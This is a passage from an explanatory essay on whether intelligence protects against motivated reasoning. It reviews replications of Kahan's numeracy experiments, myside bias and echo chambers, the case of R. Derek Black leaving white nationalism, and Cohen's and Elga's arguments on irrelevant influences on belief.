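Kahan and colleagues consider this rational for the individual. One person's opinion of gun control has no effect on crime, but someone who holds the wrong opinion can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes economic opportunities. The researchers think the habit is a disaster for a democracy, since voters who all reason this way can't agree on the facts.

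The evidence that the gap widens from 25 to 45 points is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so it could be as small as 4. It also comes from a single topic, and few participants had high numeracy scores.

### Repeating the experiment

Many researchers have repeated the experiment, and most have not found that the gap widens with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to replicate the effect in 2017. A guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) discussed whether their replication was convincing, and Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of volunteers do not represent typical Americans. Nurse and Grant did find the effect in Australia, using data on climate change. Persson and colleagues (2021) then repeated the experiment with a much larger sample of 3,000 people and set their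 analysis plan beforehand. According to Yu and Opfer, Persson's team found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to answer the complaint about samples by using a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel was good enough. In January 2022, 2,355 people each read a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The tables used the numbers from the original experiment.

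Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by practically the same amount whether the right answer was welcome or not. The gap therefore did not widen with numeracy for liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans, or clearly widen on any of the five topics. On gun control, the pattern was the reverse of the original pattern. Less numerate participants were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, and more numerate participants were 2 points more accurate, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

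Yu and Opfer repeated the skin-cream and gun problems with 1,000 adults recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They too found no reliable widening of the gap by party or ideology. In an unplanned analysis, however, they grouped participants by their earlier opinions of gun control or the cream. More numerate people then did relatively better on tables that agreed with their own opinion, even those about skin cream.

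This seems to support a form of the original finding, but there are reasons to doubt it. On guns, participants as a whole were no more accurate when the table matched their beliefs (50%) than when it didn't (52%). On skin cream, they were much less accurate when it matched their beliefs (37%) than when it didn't (61%). More numerate participants also did worse than others on the two versions in which the ban or the cream had worked, so it is unclear how many participants read the tables carefully.

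McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, ran three studies with 2,799 people and examined the reasons for their answers as well as whether the answers were right. People again reached the right conclusion about gun control more often when they liked it. The size of this bias was unrelated to numeracy or effort, and training in statistics did not reduce it. People who reached a right answer they liked had often done so for a bad reason, which is a problem for Kahan's explanation that skilled people find welcome answers by calculating properly.

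Otten and colleagues, in *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026), asked people to communicate about flawed scientific evidence, some of it in line with their beliefs and some against them. In both experiments, people who were good at judging evidence let their beliefs affect what they communicated, but no more than others did. The skilled reasoners' accounts were also more accurate and more open overall.

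Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, conclude from the follow-up studies that the wider own-side gap among numerate people has not replicated, with one possible exception. The gap itself is more robust, though its size varies. They cite an experiment in which 69% of people read a table correctly when it fitted their beliefs and 51% when it didn't. The gap doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 Americans tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

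Gustafsson's team also tried making the evidence easier to read. They gave each of 974 British adults a table about either the skin cream or a disputed question, whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. They then showed each person the same table with instructions for the calculation, which reduced the bias on the prayer-room question only slightly. In a second experiment they added the percentages to the table, and the bias shrank substantially. Baker and colleagues had earlier found in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* that choosing numbers with a more obvious pattern made little difference, perhaps because people still had to work out the percentages themselves. People seem to fall back on their existing beliefs when evidence is hard to read, so part of the bias may be a way of coping with difficulty.

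### When it is reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence

Even a gap that did widen with ability would not prove motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explain why in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). Liberals and conservatives differ both in which side they want to be right and in what they already believe the facts are, so comparing them in an experiment cannot show whether they are protecting their side or relying on those beliefs. Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable, as when an adult doubts bathroom scales that show a weight of 20 kilograms.

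The same logic applies to research from an unfamiliar source. Suppose half of all studies on a policy are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and right only 50% of the time, by chance. A woman who is 80% sure the policy works reads a study without knowing which kind it is.

- If the study finds that the policy works, the chance that it is sound is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%.
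- If it finds that the policy fails, the chance is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

Given what she believes, a sound study has a 0.74 chance of finding that the policy works (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a 0.26 chance of finding the opposite. She is right to trust the welcome study more, and would be even if she didn't care whether the policy worked. A man who is 80% sure that the policy fails should put more trust in the study that found it fails.

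This could also produce Kahan's result. A liberal who expects gun bans to cut crime has reason to suspect they have misread a table that seems to show the opposite. Checking is sensible, and a numerate person is more likely to find the error. Expectations seem to have mattered in the original study, where participants of average politics were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had raised crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to be ineffective.

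In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan agrees that researchers must separate motivated reasoning from an honest search for the truth, and proposes an experimental design for doing so. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre ask whether the process Kahan describes involves any motivation.

In the best available test, Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their views on the topic before showing them the table. In an analysis that accounted for these views, participants were 6.1 points more likely to be right if the answer agreed with what they already believed, but the gap by political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs therefore matter, but they don't explain most of the partisan gap, unless the survey's few questions measured them badly.

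The objection only partly defends people who never change their minds. In the example, an unfavourable study should still lower the woman's confidence in the policy from 80% to 63%, and a second independent one should lower it to 42%. Someone who starts at 99% needs six such studies before concluding that the policy probably fails. A childhood in which everyone agrees could easily leave a person 99% sure of something false. That person could then dismiss several good objections in a row without weighing any of them wrongly, and the belief would look entrenched. But this reasoning does not excuse someone who is as sure as ever after dozens of independent objections.

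### Myside bias and the bias blind spot

Reading a table in a way that suits one's own views is one example of myside bias, the tendency to seek, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak summed up their research on the bias in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). Across many kinds of task, they found very little relation between the size of the bias and intelligence.

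In one of these experiments, Stanovich and West told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. About three-quarters thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was just as dangerous, and only about half of them thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores favoured their own country's car as much as the others did. Testing only students could hide a weak relationship between test scores and this bias, as in the research on religion, but probably not a strong one.

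Intelligence does help with some other errors, such as mistakes in logic and probability that people recognise once someone points them out. Myside bias may be different because an argument for one's own side can be valid. The bias lies in which arguments a person looks for and how closely they examine the others, and intelligence tests don't measure that. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three newer experiments in which people's existing beliefs affected how they judged political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

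People also tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. West, Stanovich and Russell Meserve (2012) described well-known errors of judgement to students and asked how prone they and other people were to each. The students rated themselves as less prone, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

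Able people make fewer mistakes on some of these tasks, so they may have good reason to feel less prone to error. But that confidence would be misplaced when it comes to myside bias. Someone who was always the cleverest child in a sheltered community might assume they would have noticed by now if the community were wrong, and nothing in these findings supports that assumption.

### What is left of the claim about intelligence

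Overall, the experiments suggest that cognitive ability barely changes how much people favour their own side. The claim that it makes the bias worse rests mainly on the 2013 experiment, and the most representative repeat contradicts it. There is also little evidence that cognitive ability protects against the bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a set of studies from 2024, found that more numerate people judged two invented studies more even-handedly, but could not establish whether numeracy reduces bias towards one's own opinion.

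Ability still helps people reach the truth, because it improves their reading of welcome and unwelcome evidence equally. An able partisan may favour their own side as much as a less able one does, but will more often understand a table of data that contradicts their views.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, note that political disagreements in the United States tend to be greatest among the most cognitively sophisticated members of the opposing parties. If ability doesn't increase bias, something else must explain this pattern. Able partisans may follow politics more closely and know better what their side believes, or they may have heard more evidence from sources they trust. Feelings could also play a part. *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity* (2024) found that people with higher cognitive ability showed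 more favouritism and hostility towards ideological groups. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first thought, was unrelated to either. Disliking the other side could make a person less willing to listen to it, though that is different from misreading evidence.

None of this research tested childhood beliefs directly. The participants were adults who spent about ten minutes on an online survey, and nobody asked them how they were raised. A conservative who misread the gun table might have learned to oppose gun control from parents, or might have started opposing it at 40. Participants also had to say what an invented table showed, which they could do correctly without changing any belief. Most Americans have heard both sides of the gun debate many times, so the experiments show how people treat one more piece of evidence in a familiar dispute, not how they respond to the first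 serious objection to a belief that nobody around them has ever doubted.

The participants also had little at stake. In Kahan's theory, people protect a belief because losing it would damage their standing in a group, so the effect should be strongest where the group can harm them most. An American who misreads a table in an anonymous survey risks nothing, whereas a Hasidic father who concludes that the Torah has human authors could lose his marriage and his job. Reasoning ability might matter more in his case, either because he would need all his skill to keep believing or because he would need it to judge the evidence fairly despite what he could lose. Researchers have not run the experiment on people in his position.

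## R. Derek Black and the white nationalist movement

Adrianne Black, an American historian, risked losing her family when she changed her mind about politics. She grew up as the presumed heir to the white nationalist movement, which holds that races should live apart and that a Jewish conspiracy promotes multiculturalism at white people's expense. She argued for it on national television at ten and publicly renounced it at 24.

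Black published her memoir, *The Klansman's Son* (2024), under the name R. Derek Black. Her speakers' agency, Authors Unbound, says she has since changed her name, and the Jewish Book Council gives her pronoun as "she". Most of what others have written about her uses her earlier name and "he".

### A childhood as a spokesperson

Black's father, Don Black, is a former grand wizard of the Ku Klux Klan who founded Stormfront, often described as the first major hate site on the internet. Her godfather was David Duke, another former Klan leader. Eli Saslow, a reporter who wrote a book about her, says in NEA's *How Higher Education Helped Derek Black Renounce White Supremacy* that her parents took her out of school in second or third grade and taught her at home.

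At ten, Black built a Stormfront page for children. A month later, in October 1999, she went on a daytime talk show with her father. In *Growing Up Racist*, an excerpt from her memoir, she recalls that he repeatedly asked whether she was sure, which made her feel respected. When the family watched the broadcast, they were disappointed that she had used the word "racist" and told her to say "racialist" next time. At 19 she won a seat on a local Republican committee, but the party refused to seat her. She later hosted a radio show with her father.

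Black's parents did not hide other views from her. She grew up in West Palm Beach, a diverse city, received thousands of hateful emails, and heard the talk show's audience boo. Her parents were atheists, but they sent her to Sunday school so that she could never say they had kept religion from her. They also told her she had to read, understand and justify white nationalism for herself.

But they left her little real choice. In Chicago Humanities' *Adrianne Black*, recorded in 2024, she says her family's message was that they had found the truth, and that anyone who learned it and turned away was a coward. She heard criticism constantly, but from people she had learned not to trust. At the end of her first television interview, she called after the host, "They don't understand us."

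### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other views, from echo chambers, where they have learned to distrust outsiders. A bubble can form by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. These intelligent, reliable friends would keep him informed about opera, but he might not hear that his country was sliding into fascism. He might also become too confident, because everyone he heard from would agree. He compares this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and takes each one as further proof of the headline.

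An echo chamber builds up insiders' authority and discredits outsiders. To belong, a person has to accept certain core beliefs, including those that justify distrusting outsiders.

Evidence that would change the minds of people in a bubble can even strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber. Members of an online forum believed that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. One of them went in with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. Other members decided that he was an actor paid by the conspirators.

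By these definitions, Black grew up in an echo chamber, although she wrote in 2013 of "having grown past my bubble". In her 2024 essay *I Was a White Nationalist*, she recalls that people earned their place in the movement by showing commitment and learning its arguments, and that they agreed on who their enemies were.

Nguyen describes an imaginary teenager with a similar upbringing, whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. It is reasonable for a child to believe them, and the teenager already distrusts outsiders before entering the wider world. The teenager may be curious, read widely and check every expert's credentials, but will judge them using beliefs learned at home. Careful investigation then increases the teenager's trust in the community and reduces trust in outsiders. If the teenager had met the outsiders first, the community's view would probably have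 looked absurd.

### Discrediting critics in advance

Parents can protect a belief by telling their children what critics will say before any critic says it. The philosopher Endre Begby named this tactic in *Evidential Preemption* (2021). He argues that it can change both how a person responds to later evidence and how they ought to respond.

An invented example shows how this works. A girl is 90% sure of what her community teaches. She assumes that an informed outsider would object 80% of the time if the teaching were false and 20% of the time if it were true. An outsider objects. The chance that the teaching is true is now:

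(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%

A second independent objection would lower it to 36%, and a third to 12%.

Now suppose that her parents have taught her that outsiders hate the community and will object 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. After the first objection, the chance is:

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 90%

It would still be 90% after a hundred objections. A girl who was better at mathematics would get the same answer, because the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is in the assumption about outsiders that she got from her parents.

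Her confidence can even rise. If she thinks that outsiders would be abusive 90% of the time if the teaching were true and 60% of the time if it were false, one abusive email raises her confidence in the teaching from 90% to 93%. The hate mail Black received may have had a similar effect.

Tim Butzer argues in *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024) that the warning itself doesn't give anyone a reason to ignore later evidence. If a stranger says that it is 2 p.m. but that other people may say it is 4 p.m., the listener should trust the stranger less. If a professor of constitutional law says that a Supreme Court decision was wrong but that others will defend it, the listener can reasonably discount what people in a bar later say about it, but only because the professor knows more than they do. The listener has no such reason to discount an equally eminent professor.

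Butzer's argument concerns speakers who simply mention an opposing view and assert their own. Begby also describes a second form, in which the speaker attacks the opponents' reliability. Black's upbringing included both. Butzer's main point still applies to Black's case, since a warning about outsiders deserves no more trust than the person who gives it. A ten-year-old may have no better source than her parents. At college, Black met people whose honesty and intelligence she could judge for herself.

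### New College of Florida

In 2010, aged 21, Black transferred to New College, a public college in Sarasota with about 850 students and a reputation for left-wing politics. Susan Burns (2019), in *R. Derek Black Was the Heir Apparent to America's White Nationalist Movement*, reports that Don Black was not worried and said on the radio that his child would change the "little commies" there, not the other way round.

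Black told nobody at the college who she was and stayed out of earshot when she phoned in to the radio show. She became friends with a Peruvian immigrant and with Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jew, and began dating a Jewish woman. In 2011, while she was studying in Germany, a student writing a thesis on the far right found out who she was and posted the evidence on the college's email forum. Hundreds of messages followed. Many students wanted the college to expel her, and some called her an idiot or compared her to Hitler. Her girlfriend stopped speaking to her. Students shut down the campus for a day of protest and teaching about racism.

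At first the condemnation made her more active. She organised a seminar in the mountains of Tennessee to teach white nationalists how to argue with anti-racists.

Stevenson instead invited Black to the dinner he held in his dorm room every Friday for Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest. He asked the other guests not to mention white nationalism, because he expected her to become defensive and never return if they did. In On Being's *Befriending Radical Disagreement* (2018), an interview with them both, Stevenson recalls that some friends stopped coming because they did not want to be around her. Black came for two years. She says that an argument would have been more comfortable, because she had given interviews since childhood and had statistics ready. She had no prepared answer to enjoying the company of people whom white nationalists wanted to remove from the country.

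The arguments took place elsewhere, mostly with Allison Gornick, Stevenson's roommate. Gornick at first refused to be in the same room as Black, but they got to know each other after an afternoon on the same sailboat. One evening on a dormitory roof, she asked Black to explain her beliefs. Over the next two years Gornick sent Black academic studies on race, crime and IQ, and showed her where the movement misused statistics. Black came to accept, for example, that she could not rank races by comparing IQ scores from around the world, because the tests depend on culture.

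Black wanted her case to rest on good evidence, so she dropped arguments that failed, and each time she thought she was becoming a better white nationalist. Eventually she had no evidence left, and she still had the friends. Black also could not answer when someone from the dinners came to one of her seminars and asked why so many of those present wanted to deny the Holocaust if the movement was about loving one's own people.

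Her beliefs changed before her public position did. When a private message she had sent to fellow students became public, she said she was still a white nationalist, to avoid damaging her relationship with her family. Gornick told her that leaving quietly was not enough after the harm she had done. In July 2013 Black sent a letter renouncing white nationalism to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups. The Center's *Leaving White Nationalism* includes a slightly shortened version.

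Her father was shocked; she had spent the previous weekend at the family home, helping him replace windows. Other white nationalists responded with fury and conspiracy theories, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Racists React With Shock, Anger to Fellow Activist's Renunciation* (2013). Nguyen's account would predict the conspiracy theories, since they explain why someone left without suggesting that the movement might be wrong. Black's family banished her from the house. She and her parents later resumed contact, but she lost touch with everyone else in the movement.

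### What changed her mind

Black has explained her change of mind many times, and her explanations differ. In a message to The Daily Beast less than two weeks after the letter appeared (*Renounced Racist Derek Black Speaks Out*, 2013), she credited friends who told her she was wrong, gave specific reasons and listened to her replies. People who denounced her without ever speaking to her "did not have a positive impact", she wrote. She accepted that others had a right to express their discomfort with her, but said this had not contributed to the change either.

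In 2018 she told On Being that both the outrage and the private conversations had been necessary. Outrage alone, she said, would have made her a firmer white nationalist, but she would never have begun the conversations without it. She had shrugged off abuse from strangers for ten years. But at New College, people she knew and respected were telling her that she was hurting them, and she wanted to find out why. In the 2024 conversation she put still more weight on their anger, and objected to people who use her story to recommend inviting Nazis to dinner.

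The later accounts may be better because Black had had more time to think, but she also uses them to make an argument. She says she decided to write the memoir after the 2020 election, when she felt people no longer saw condemnation as important. The 2013 account is closer to the events, but she wrote it while she was still angry about some of her critics. In both the early and later accounts, Black says that strangers' abuse did not help and that evidence from a friend did.

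In *I Was a White Nationalist*, Black explains why a friend could change her mind when strangers could not. All her life she had heard that critics did not understand the movement. After months of listening, Gornick could state Black's beliefs as well as Black could, and still thought they were wrong in every respect.

The earlier calculation helps explain why this mattered. A warning that outsiders are ignorant or hateful gives a child a reason to discount ignorant and hateful critics, but it does not prepare her for one who understands the belief, cares about her and rejects it. Suppose Black thought she had a 5% chance of meeting such a person if white nationalism was true, and a 20% chance if it was false. Meeting one should lower her confidence from 90% to 69%, by as much as any informed objection would have without her parents' warning.

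Nguyen uses Black as an example of escape from an echo chamber. He agrees that trust in an outsider was the turning point, though he credits Stevenson's kindness and does not mention Gornick. More radically, he thinks a person must then suspend all their beliefs and start again, giving every source a fair hearing as a newborn might. He argues that they cannot correct the false beliefs one at a time because those beliefs support one another. He calls this fresh start a "social epistemic reboot" and compares it to Descartes's resolution to discard whatever he had learned in childhood and rebuild his knowledge from certainties.

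Black's account fits only part of this theory. She spent years rebuilding her worldview, and she says that learning the history and science of race took much longer than the change in her feelings. But she did most of this after rejecting the movement. Before then, she gave up her arguments one by one while she still considered herself a white nationalist. If her memory is accurate, someone can leave an echo chamber without first doubting everything, provided they trust one critic enough to examine the arguments in turn.

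Black's intelligence served the movement for years before it helped her leave. At 14 she was using crime figures and IQ scores to confuse adult interviewers. Saslow told Burns that Black was "smart enough to find his way out", but her intelligence does not explain why she changed her mind at college and not earlier. It may have helped her to follow Gornick's statistics once she was willing to listen. Her wish to believe only what she could support with evidence, which her parents had encouraged, seems to have mattered too.

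Evidence was not enough to make her leave either. In *A Personal Journey From White Nationalism to Antiracism*, she says that after she stopped believing the evidence for white nationalism, fear of losing everyone she loved still kept her from condemning the movement. For a time she was in the same position as the ultra-Orthodox Jews who keep the commandments in public after losing their faith.

### Reasonable trust or bad character

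Neil Levy's defence of creationists is part of his wider argument that false beliefs mostly come from reasonable trust in a bad information environment. People have to take so much on trust that they look for signs of who is worth believing, such as qualifications, agreement among many people, and evidence that a speaker shares their values. Levy considers this rational. But some people pollute the environment by faking these signs, for example by setting up institutes that look scholarly or by hiring experts to cast doubt on solid research. Someone who sensibly relies on the signs will then end up with false beliefs. Levy therefore argues that cleaning up the environment would do much more than teaching individuals to reason better.

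Black's childhood fits this argument well. At white nationalist conferences she met tenured biology professors who told her that the movement's claims about race were true. Asking a biology professor is normally a good way for a teenager to check a biological claim.

Other philosophers put more of the blame on character. Quassim Cassam, whose view Nguyen summarises, imagines a man called Oliver who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job and can cite plenty of websites to support this. Cassam thinks the best explanation for Oliver's belief is that he is gullible about those websites, cynical about the mainstream media, and closed-minded. These are intellectual vices, or bad habits of thought. Other people with access to the same internet do not share Oliver's belief.

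Both views can explain why Black ignored her critics for ten years. Cassam could call it closed-mindedness, and Levy could say that she was following the advice of people she had good reason to trust. The timing favours Levy's explanation, because Black began to change after she moved to a place with different people. She told Burns she did not think this would have happened at the University of Florida, where she could have found company that did not challenge her.

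The vice view may better explain people who join as adults. Corinna Burt, whose interview appears beside Black's letter in *Leaving White Nationalism*, had liberal parents and grew up in a liberal university town. Nobody taught her as a child to distrust other sources. While working in the funeral industry, she came to associate violence with Black and Mexican people, found Stormfront online, and then joined a neo-Nazi group. Black says that everyone who comes to the movement has trouble with moral ambiguity and needs the world to be either right or wrong, which is closer to a character flaw than to bad luck.

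If Levy is right, echo chambers are harmful because of what their members believe, and a similar structure could protect true beliefs. Nguyen allows that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people. In *There is no fresh air*, Brian Carey and Elizabeth Ventham argue that definitions like Nguyen's fit almost every group, so nobody can avoid echo chambers and some are good for us. New College may be an example of a good one. Its students broadly agreed that racism was wrong, repeated this to one another, and treated friendship with Derek Black as betrayal.

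Nguyen could reply that an echo chamber discredits people just for being outsiders, whereas the students had read what Black had said in public. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) rejects the idea that a bubble or an echo chamber can be harmless, and argues that anyone in one should try to get out. Someone brought up to think that everyone outside is lying would find that advice hard to follow.

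### How far she was to blame

Nguyen thinks people in an epistemic bubble are usually at fault, because they could easily look at other sources and are too lazy to do so. He also blames many people who enter an echo chamber as adults. But he thinks someone raised in one may be blameless, since they trusted their parents, as any child would, and then investigated the world in good faith. Cassam leaves room for a similar conclusion. He separates responsibility from blame, so a false belief can result from a person's own vices without being their fault, if they acquired those vices when very young.

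Black does not excuse herself. She told Burns that many children grow up in the movement and most do not become activists, whereas she built a website, hosted a radio show and trained others to argue. Nguyen's point is about her beliefs rather than these actions. A person may be blameless for believing something false and still be to blame for campaigning on it, especially after hearing from the people it hurts.

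Her age also matters. Few people would blame a ten-year-old for a television interview that her father had arranged. But when she organised the Tennessee seminar at 22, hundreds of fellow students had already told her that her views were harmful. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to doubt a view merely because they inherited it, but the students' objections gave Black a more direct reason to doubt hers.

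### The limits of a single case

Black left white nationalism, so a childhood in which critics are discredited does not always fix a person's beliefs for life. Her story cannot show how often people like her leave, since she is well known because she left. Someone who grew up in the movement, went to a similar college and kept the same beliefs would be much less likely to attract a biographer.

Her case is also unusual. In an article for Tel Aviv University, Carl Yonker notes that she was born into the movement, unlike its typical recruit. As its presumed leader, she had more to lose than most members, but also more practice in argument. She went to a tiny college where almost everyone knew who she was.

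Several things changed for Black at once. She moved away from home, made Jewish and immigrant friends, faced public condemnation, and spent two years discussing evidence with Gornick, whom she later married. We cannot tell from her story which of these was necessary, and she may not know herself. According to The New York Review of Books, David Duke also faced outrage from liberals in college, but it made him more confident. Perhaps he had no friend like Gornick, or would not have listened to one.

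Black says that researchers regularly cite her as proof of their theories of persuasion, and that some of those theories contradict one another. Her story is even less useful for judging the effect of intelligence, because it includes no comparison with less able children from the movement. Measuring that effect would require following many children raised in the movement into adulthood, including those who never gave an interview, and recording which ones still believed what their parents had taught them.

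## The scholar who would have believed otherwise

Black gave up her parents' politics after a friend spent two years going through the evidence with her. Many people try a quicker argument: "You only believe that because of your upbringing." This offers evidence only about where the belief came from. If the remark is accurate, should a careful person become less sure of the belief?

Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on its truth. For example, growing up in San Francisco may have shaped a woman's views on gay rights, but it is not evidence that those views are correct.

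Much of the debate starts with G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher from Montreal. His parents were Jewish communists, and from the age of four he went to a Jewish communist school, which closed after police raids when he was eleven. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture he published in 2000, Cohen compares this upbringing to a religious one. The communists he grew up among had their own texts and hymns, some set to gospel tunes, and firmly believed things that most people thought obviously false.

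Cohen imagines identical twins who grow up apart and meet at twenty, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them, so arguing changes nothing. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their beliefs, although neither has heard a new argument. This realisation need not trouble their shared Christianity until they meet a Jewish triplet, or their belief in God until they meet an atheist quadruplet. People without a twin face the same difficulty, he says, because they can easily imagine the twin they might have had.

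Cohen does not think this threatens everything people learn at home. Someone who believes that the Earth is round might have believed it was flat with different parents, but can point to overwhelming evidence. The twins can't do this if each admits that the other's case is about as good as her own. He sets out the problem as an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to hold a belief over its rival while knowing that one lacks good reason to prefer it.
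2. People lack good reason to prefer a belief if they cannot justifiably think that their grounds are better than the other side's.
3. Many people can easily come to see that upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold a belief and not its rival.

It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen could not easily fault any of the premises, but he found the conclusion hard to accept because most people do not consider an ordinary thoughtful Catholic or socialist irrational. He was not sure whether the argument was sound.

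### Oxford and Harvard

Some people would happily accept the conclusion, because they think religious and political beliefs are suspect anyway and that a rational person should stick to scientific and technical matters. Cohen replied with the example of a dry, technical belief from his own training.

In 1961 he could have gone to either Harvard or Oxford for graduate study. He chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Philosophers at Oxford cared a great deal about the difference between analytic truths, which depend only on the meanings of words, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples "Pediatricians are doctors," which is analytic, and "Pediatricians are rich," which is synthetic. At Harvard, Willard Van Orman Quine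 had argued that philosophers cannot sort truths this way, because all truths depend on how the world is.

Cohen read Quine's article against the analytic/synthetic distinction in his second year. He did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to reject the article for that reason. He worked hard at Quine's arguments, read replies to them and decided that the arguments were bad. He later noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

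Cohen gives no figures, so the pattern rests on his impression of his colleagues. An invented example shows why it would matter. Suppose 90 of every 100 Oxford students accept the distinction and only 10 of every 100 at Harvard do. Among 100 students from each school:

if the distinction is sound, 90 + 10 = 100 of the 200 are right

if it is not, 10 + 90 = 100 of the 200 are right

Either way, half of these highly trained people are wrong, so as a group they do no better than chance. Cohen needs some reason to think he is in the half that is right.

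One possible reason is that he heard a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than he would have heard at Harvard. Cohen thought this could explain how intelligent people come to disagree but would not help them decide what to believe. Harvard students had presumably heard an equally deep case against the distinction.

Cohen's example also bears on whether intelligence protects people from their upbringing. He was an able student who examined the strongest opposing argument he knew and tried to be fair to it. He still agreed with his teachers, as the Harvard students did with theirs. He may have been right, but his careful reading did not remove the influence that worried him.

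### Elga's coin toss

Students often choose a school because they already like its views, so its graduates would tend to share those views even if nobody there had changed their minds. Cohen knew little about Oxford philosophy when he arrived, so self-selection is unlikely to explain his case. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, rules it out completely by having a scholar toss a coin to choose between the schools. The coin removes self-selection, as the lottery for internet access in Beijing did. Elga also assumes that the scholar would have seen the same relevant evidence at either school.

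The scholar goes to Oxford, accepts the distinction, and learns that he would have rejected it at Harvard. He might decide that Oxford biased him, or that it enlightened him and he was lucky not to have gone to Harvard. Elga thinks the right response depends on how Oxford influenced him, and gives two versions of the story.

In the version Elga calls Same Standards, both schools teach students to judge arguments in the same way, but the students trust the local experts too much. At Harvard they accept arguments from Quine that they would find flawed if they applied their own standards properly. At Oxford they are just as lenient with the local defenders of the distinction. Elga thinks a scholar who learns this should become much less confident.

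Elga compares the scholar to a pilot at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement without the sufferer noticing. The pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then realises that she is flying high enough to be affected. She should doubt the calculation even if it looks sound, because it would look sound to her whether or not her judgement was impaired. This holds even if she is unaffected and has made no mistake. Elga jokes that the American Philosophical Association should give new graduate students a similar warning.

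In the other version, Different Standards, each school teaches its own way of weighing evidence, and the students apply it perfectly. So the scholar has no special reason to think he has reasoned badly by his own standards, and Elga says he need not become less confident.

Elga expects readers to object to the scholar keeping the beliefs learned at Oxford, since the two schools cannot both be right and the scholar had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view. He answers that this worry is no worse than a much older one, that any set of beliefs might be perfectly coherent and still unjustified. Nobody has an independent reason to think that their own beliefs are justified. If that isn't enough to make everyone give up their beliefs, he argues, the scholar's lack of an independent reason to trust Oxford isn't enough either.

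The comparison is open to question because the scholar has a more specific reason for doubt than the general worry that a person could be wrong. He knows that one of two schools, either of which he could just as easily have attended, teaches a mistake.

Elga considers a similar objection. Suppose a coin toss last night decided whether someone would put your brain in a vat and feed it the experiences you would have had anyway. Elga agrees that it would be silly to conclude that you must have been lucky. He thinks people can step back from what they see and treat it as possibly faulty, as a driver does with a mirror that makes cars look farther away, but they cannot always do this with their overall judgement, because they would need that judgement to correct it.

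To show this, Elga imagines a woman called Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide whether to give her a drug that would make arguments for God seem more persuasive. They later show her the drug and a film of the injection, so she should believe them. She will still have some opinion about God after taking all this into account, and she should accept that the coin helped to decide it. If it were never reasonable to stand by such an opinion, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin had shaped their judgement, which Elga considers absurd.

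This shows at most that people may sometimes stand by a judgement that came from a coin toss. It does not show which judgements these are, and Jill could respond by becoming much less certain of either view.

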